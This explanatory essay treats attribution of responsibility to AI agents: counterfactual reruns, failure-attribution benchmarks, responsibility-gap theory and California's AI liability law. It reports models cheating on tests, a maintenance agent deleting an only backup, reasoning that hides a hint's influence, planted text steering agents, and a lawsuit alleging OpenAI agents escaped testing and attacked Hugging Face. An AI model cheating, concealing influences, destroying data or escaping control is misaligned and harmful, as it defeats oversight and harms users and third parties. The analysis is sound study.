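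Sometimes an outcome can't be traced to a single decision. In another experiment, they gave a model exam questions with a hint that a professor favored a certain wrong answer, and selected 40 cases in which the hint swayed the model but the model's reasoning never mentioned the hint. They then moved the reasoning, sentence by sentence, into a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the professor's answer, usually with no sudden jump. The hint had slightly biased many steps, such as which facts the model recalled and whether it stopped to reconsider. An attacker's planted text could influence an agent in the same way, and no single sentence in the log would then show where the agent went wrong.

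If the agent uses tools, the company must restore not only the text but also the disk, the mailbox and anything else the agent has changed. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026), which uses branching runs to train agents, also requires the branches to start from a shared state. Branching also saves money. If everything before a decision costs $9 to run and everything after it costs $1, ten complete reruns cost $100, but ten branches from a saved copy cost $19.

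*TRACE* (2026) calls the original continuation the factual branch and the new ones counterfactual branches. The second term is slightly too strong, because the new branches use new random draws. They can show roughly how often the backup would survive if the agent left the folder alone, but not whether it would have survived that night.

### Comparing models and instructions

A simpler approach is to put different models in the same environment. If one misbehaves much more often than another, the environment alone can't explain the difference. In an invented example, three models take the same tests, and model X cheats in 1% of runs, model Y in 50% and model Z in 60%.

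Such results would be good evidence that cheating depends heavily on the model, but the share attributed to the model would depend on which other model it is compared with. By the excess-risk formula, about 98% of model Z's cheating is due to using it rather than model X, but only 17% is due to using it rather than model Y. Whichever comparison is used, the people who designed the tests may still be partly responsible, because every cheating rate would have been zero if the tests had offered no opportunity to cheat.

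Measured cheating rates also depend on what testers can detect. The US standards agency NIST searched old test records for cheating and checked each reported case by hand, but warned that it might have missed others. It described its figures as detections by its current tool, not as absolute claims about any model. If some models cheat more subtly than others, a ranking by detected cheating could make them look better than they are.

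The opposite experiment keeps the model fixed and changes what it reads. Macar and colleagues gave one model the same résumés under different names, which suggested different ethnicities and genders. On average, 77.5% of the name's effect on hiring decisions showed up in the kinds of sentences the model wrote while reasoning, although such reasoning almost never mentions ethnicity or gender. The name therefore changed the decision mostly by changing the model's own assessment of the candidate.

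The company could combine the two experiments by testing two models with two sets of instructions. Suppose it gets these results, which are invented:

| | "Free up space" | "Free up space, but never delete an only copy" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A deletes an only copy | 40% of runs | 2% of runs |
| Model B deletes an only copy | 5% of runs | 2% of runs |

Changing the model prevents 35 deletions in 100 runs with the short instruction, but none with the longer one. Changing the instruction prevents 38 deletions for model A, but only 3 for model B. The high deletion rate requires both model A and the short instruction, so no fixed share of the deletions can be attributed to either one. The company can still see that either change alone would prevent most of the deletions.

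### Finding the agent and step that went wrong

When a team of agents fails at a task, developers usually read the log to find which agent made the crucial mistake and when. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do this instead. The paper calls a mistake decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have made the task succeed. If a run has several such mistakes, the paper picks the earliest.

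The Who&When benchmark contains 184 failures from 127 teams of agents. Three experts spent about 84 hours labeling the logs, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. In 2025, the best methods identified the agent responsible for the failure in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in 14.2%. Random guessing would have achieved about 21% and 12%, so the models were useful for finding the agent but hardly better than chance at finding the step. Giving a model the whole log at once worked best for finding the agent, while showing it one step at a time worked best for finding the step.

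Results have improved since then, but unevenly. In *DeFA* (2026), a simple method that goes through the log step by step found the exact faulty step in 22% to 27% of the Who&When failures, and came within three steps in about 60%. In *ReCast* (2026), a method trained specifically to find faulty steps identified the right one in 84% of cases on one newer benchmark, but in only 36% and 27% on the two parts of another. On the part where it scored 36%, its top five suggestions included the right step 78% of the time, which could save a developer a lot of reading. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves single-agent runs out of its tests on one benchmark because accuracy on them is already close to the maximum.

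A model can name the agent responsible for a failure without understanding what went wrong. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, given complete logs from one set of failures, picked the right agent 60% of the time but the right step only 7% of the time. Even when it picked the right agent, its reason was often wrong.

High scores can mislead too. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that, on every benchmark it examined, some crude rule that never compares steps could match or beat GPT-4.1. On one benchmark, declaring every agent faulty tied with GPT-4.1 on a standard measure, though not on a stricter one. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) identifies the position of the labeled step as the main problem. If the labeled mistakes tend to come at the same point in a run, a program can score well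 by guessing that point without reading the run. The paper therefore counts only the improvement over such a guess.

One difficulty is that "the step where it went wrong" has more than one meaning. Zhang and colleagues look for the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the task. *CoEvo-RSI* defines the decisive step as the one at which the failure becomes unrecoverable. Suppose the maintenance agent misreads the inventory at 1:40, moves the folder to the trash at 2:00 and empties the trash at 3:00. Under the first definition, the decisive step is the misreading at 1:40, which is a but-for cause of the loss. Under the second, it is emptying the trash at 3:00, the choice that guaranteed the loss and the one the achievement stit would identify. A method that perfectly finds the step meant by one definition would score zero if the labels followed the other.

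Zhang and colleagues' definition also favors early steps in the log. Because it allows all the later steps to be corrected too, the first real mistake will nearly always count as decisive, even if a competent colleague could easily have caught it afterward. The definition assumes that a correction either saves the task or doesn't, so it can't account for one that would only have improved the odds.

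The company could account for chance by correcting the suspected step and rerunning the agent from there many times. Some recent methods include such replays. If the backup survives in 95 of 100 runs when the company corrects the inventory at 1:40, but in only 10 of 100 when it leaves the mistake in place, the misreading mattered a great deal, even though the agent could still have saved the backup at any time before 3:00.

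Without reruns, these methods are more reliable for finding patterns than for explaining single incidents. When Zhang and colleagues added up the results for one widely used team of agents, all three of their methods matched the experts' judgment of which agent made decisive mistakes most often, even though the methods were wrong about many individual runs. A developer could use those totals to decide which agent to improve first, but not to determine which agent lost a particular customer's files.

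## Does attributing an outcome to an AI agent make it responsible?

Even if the maintenance agent's own choice destroyed the backup, the agent may not be responsible for the loss. A toddler who pulls a vase off a table has broken it, but nobody seriously blames the toddler.

### What responsibility requires

List holds that free will is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility. A system that meets his three conditions for free will also needs moral agency, which includes a capacity for moral thought. Great apes plausibly choose between alternatives and control what they do, but List thinks non-human animals largely lack the capacity for moral thought.

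List doesn't explain how to recognize moral thought in a machine. Language models discuss ethics fluently, so stating a moral reason is a weak test. A better test is whether moral reasons change what the agent does. The company could rerun the task, changing only what the folder holds. If the agent deletes a tester's dummy files in 60% of runs and a clinic's patient records in 1%, it is responding to something that matters morally. Even then, it may only have learned in training that deleting medical records gets a low score.

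Responsibility also requires knowledge, which is separate from general capacity because it concerns a particular act. An agent that deleted the only copy of some data because it relied on a false inventory has an excuse, however well it understands ethics.

Some philosophers also require answerability. In Keshet's version, a responsible agent can stand by its actions or disown them. The maintenance agent can write an explanation and an apology, but the reasons it gives may have had no effect on the command, and its next run may start with no record of either the explanation or the apology. Retraining the model would be more like repairing it than reproaching it.

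Corporations show that answerability doesn't require a single body or brain. List cites the philosopher Kendy Hess, who argues that corporations act freely, through their own ways of responding to reasons, and are morally responsible for what they do. But unlike a corporation, a software agent normally has no money to pay damages and no officers to reply to complaints.

### The case for holding only people responsible

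Rehak denies that AI systems bear any responsibility. In his view, agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, an alternative outcome, a conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. He thinks AI systems don't meet this standard and that calling them agents distracts from the companies and authorities that build or deploy them.

Because responsibility is on Rehak's list, he can't use the absence of agency as independent evidence that AI systems aren't responsible. His claim that they have no internal representations also conflicts with research on what language models represent. His better argument is that AI systems get their purposes from outside, and that manufacturers and operators modify them when they fail to serve those purposes. This is a good reason to hold those organizations responsible, but it doesn't rule out that the system is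 responsible too, since employees can be responsible for what they do while pursuing goals that other people set.

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* takes a position between List's and Rehak's. It relies on the "Downstream Principle", which holds that whoever receives a request and is free to refuse it is responsible for accepting it. For example, when one person throws a ball to another, the catcher decides whether to catch it. Under this principle, an AI agent is responsible for acting on a model's recommendation, though its owner keeps "ultimate responsibility". The paper suggests that people might treat AI agents first as artifacts, then as minors and only later as responsible individuals.

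The comparison with minors is useful because a child can do something on purpose while the adults in charge are still responsible for letting it happen. But the Downstream Principle seems to concern causal rather than moral responsibility. The theory behind it also attributes a kind of choice by proxy to locks and keys, which nobody would hold morally responsible.

### Responsibility gaps

If an AI agent isn't a moral agent and the people who built and operated it couldn't have known what it would do, there may be nobody to hold responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap in 2004. He argued that the makers and operators of a machine that learns can't predict its behavior well enough to control it, so blaming them for what it does would be unfair.

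But people can be responsible for a risk without predicting the particular harm. A drunk driver doesn't know whom he will hit, or whether he will hit anyone. A company that lets an unpredictable agent delete anything on its servers may not foresee which folder the agent will delete, but it can easily foresee losing one. This makes Matthias's gap much smaller, because it remains only where nobody could reasonably have foreseen that kind of harm.

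Another kind of gap can arise, even among competent adults, when several parties make a decision together, it turns out badly, and none of them could have prevented the result alone. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, study decisions in which each agent acts once, in a fixed order, and sees all the earlier choices.

An agent is **responsible** for a bad outcome if the outcome happened and, given the choices already made, the agent had an option that would have prevented it whatever later agents did. A mechanism is **gap-free** if every bad outcome has at least one responsible agent, and **diffusion-free** if no bad outcome has more than one.

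This is the prevention test, applied to each agent when its turn comes. It doesn't ask whether the agent understood or intended anything.

Suppose three programs, A, B and C, vote in that order on whether to delete the folder. The majority decides, and the disk can't fail. Four of the eight possible combinations of votes lead to deletion.

| A's vote | B's vote | C's vote | Who could have prevented the loss alone? |
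| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete | Delete | Delete | Nobody |
| Delete | Delete | Keep | Nobody |
| Delete | Keep | Delete | C |
| Keep | Delete | Delete | B and C |

Program A is never responsible, because B and C can always outvote it. Once A has voted to delete, B can't save the folder without C's help. C can save it only if the earlier votes are split. So the same voting rule can produce a gap, one responsible program or diffusion, depending on how the programs vote. If all three vote at once, none of them can be sure of saving the folder, and every row has a gap.

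When the vote is unanimous, no program counts as responsible, because none could have prevented the loss alone. Sergot's idea of a contributor gives a more natural result. If we treat the votes as one joint choice, every program that voted to delete contributed to the loss.

### Changing the order of decisions

Jiang and Naumov use the example of a dance team to show how much the order of choices can matter. The team has one woman, Ann, and two men, Bob and Charles. Each brings a red, a white and a blue costume, and the rules require a woman and a man to wear the same color. They wear three different colors, so the judges disqualify them. If they chose at the same time, none of them could have guaranteed a match. If Ann chose first, each man could have matched her, so both are responsible. If Ann chose last, she could have matched either man, and she alone is responsible.

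Reordering the decisions doesn't always close a responsibility gap. In many US states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if a board and then the governor support it. If the board refuses and the prisoner later turns out to be innocent, neither is responsible by this definition, because the board couldn't be sure that the governor would have agreed, and the governor couldn't overrule the board. But the board's refusal guaranteed the execution, so the board is responsible in the stit sense. Whether there is a gap therefore depends on which definition we use.

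A company has the same problem if it requires two programs to approve every deletion, one after the other. Both programs are responsible for losing a folder if they both wrongly approve its deletion, but neither is responsible if the first wrongly refuses and the disk fills up.

### What it costs to remove gaps and diffusion

Two results from 2025 showed that removing these problems usually means giving one agent a great deal of power. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* considers yes-or-no decisions that may take several steps, where everyone can see what happened in earlier steps. Such a decision process has no responsibility gap for either answer if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that, however the process goes, it reaches a point where one agent could guarantee either answer.

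In the paper's example, a dean can make an unpopular decision or pass it to a committee of three that votes by secret ballot. Since the dean had the power to decide the result, the dean is responsible for it either way. The committee members are never responsible, because none of them could guarantee a result alone.

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, found that removing diffusion has a similar drawback when agents take turns. Any such mechanism without diffusion must be an elected dictatorship, and with only two agents, one of them must be able to force any result from the start.

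They illustrate diffusion with the US Constitution. Suppose Congress passes a bill, the President vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto. Both Congress and the President are responsible for the bill's failure, because the President could have signed it and Congress could have overridden the veto. But if the President signs a bad bill, only Congress is responsible, because it could have overridden a veto. The model simplifies by treating Congress as a single agent that can always override.

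To avoid diffusion of responsibility between its two programs, the company would have to give one of them full control and lose the protection of a second approval. That seems unwise if a wrong deletion would do more harm than an argument about blame. Diffusion does cause real problems, but a safety lead can reduce them. A secret majority vote avoids diffusion without a dictator, but it leaves gaps in responsibility.

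Jiang and Naumov are more optimistic, partly because they look for a responsible agent only when the outcome is bad. They report that many mechanisms are then free of both gaps and diffusion, although finding out whether a given mechanism is one of them can be very hard. The difficulty comes from the form of the question. If γ means "the outcome is acceptable" and vᵢ is agent i's choice, agent i could have prevented a bad outcome when:

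> ∃vᵢ ∀vᵢ₊₁ … ∀vₙ γ

In words, agent i had a choice that would have made the outcome acceptable, whatever choices came later. To rule out gaps, we must check that every combination of choices with a bad outcome has at least one such agent. This check has three alternating layers ("for all, there is, for all") and is Π₃-complete. Ruling out diffusion takes only two layers and is Π₂-complete. Surprisingly, ruling out both at once is also Π₂-complete.

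We can write out the table for three programs, but with 30 programs and two options each, it would have more than a billion rows. No known method is efficient for every mechanism described by a compact formula, and finding one would prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

A mechanism with no formal responsibility gap can still have the gap Matthias described. If the maintenance agent makes the final decision on every deletion, it always counts as responsible for a wrong one under the definition. But if the agent isn't a moral agent, there may still be nobody to blame. Giving a person the final decision helps only if that person knows enough to make it.

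*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* gives the example of Bob, who draws one of two straws without knowing which is long. Like the bettor who can't see the coin, he doesn't deserve blame for picking the wrong one. An administrator who approves hundreds of deletions without seeing what is in the folders is in much the same position, but the company that designed the approval process is not.

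### The agent's choice is not an excuse for everyone else

An AI agent can be responsible for an outcome without making people any less responsible for it. When two people plan and commit a murder together, each can be fully responsible. The people who misplaced the only copy of the backup and let the agent delete folders still helped cause the loss, even if the agent deliberatively saw to it. They may also have known more than the agent did.

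Courts sometimes treat an independent cause as breaking the link between a defendant's conduct and the harm. A company might therefore argue that it isn't liable because its AI system made its own decision. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants in civil cases who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the privacy group EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*.

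The law only prevents a defendant from using an AI system's choice as an excuse. It doesn't rule out that AI systems make choices. Defendants can still present other defenses, including evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the fault of another "person or entity". The text leaves open whether an AI system could be such an entity. Presumably it can't, or a defendant could bring back much of the forbidden defense by assigning most of the fault to the software.

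The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis written for lawmakers before the final vote, describes the bill as largely preemptive because nobody had yet tested the autonomy defense in court. In its example, a company skips safety tests on navigation software for self-driving cars. A car using the software meets an unmarked road closure, speeds up instead of stopping, and injures a pedestrian. The pedestrian can win by proving that the company failed to test its product properly and that this caused the injury. The company can argue that the carmaker shares the fault for providing no manual override, but it can't avoid liability by saying the software decided to accelerate.

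TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that the bill risked making companies strictly liable, meaning liable even if they had been careful. The final wording addresses much of this objection, because it expressly allows evidence about foreseeability and still requires proof of negligence where the claim depends on it.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that it missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped.

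The complaint attributes the attack to both the agents and the company. It describes the agents launching a cyberattack in one sentence and calls it "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" in the next. These attributions are compatible, because the agents could have chosen to take part while OpenAI was responsible for giving them the opportunity. The state's argument also directly answers Matthias. Under that argument, OpenAI didn't need to predict which company its agents would attack if it could foresee that they might attack someone.

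California is suing OpenAI under its laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, repayment of improper gains, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. It also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27.

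*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson, who said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab had identified, and pointed to the reports and stronger safeguards that followed the attack. The spokesperson was not making the autonomy defense. If every lab knew about the problem, that may support the state's claim that the attack was foreseeable, though it could also suggest that OpenAI was no more careless than its competitors.

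Assembly Bill 316 may matter little in the case. It removes a defense and doesn't give anyone a new reason to sue. It also refers to harm to "the plaintiff", which here is the people of California rather than Hugging Face.

### Does making choices give an AI system moral status?

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. It can have moral status without being responsible for what it does, as in the case of babies. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that sufficiently robust agency might be enough for moral status, even without consciousness. On this view, a system that sets and pursues its own goals might have interests that others could frustrate. The maintenance agent would be a weak candidate for moral status, because the company sets its main goal.

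The philosopher Peter Singer holds instead that a being must be able to suffer or enjoy things to have any interests. List's account doesn't answer this objection, because he treats free will and consciousness as separate. He thinks a system could in principle have either without the other. If Singer is right, evidence that an AI agent chose an outcome supports the agent's moral status only if it is also evidence that the agent can suffer or enjoy things.
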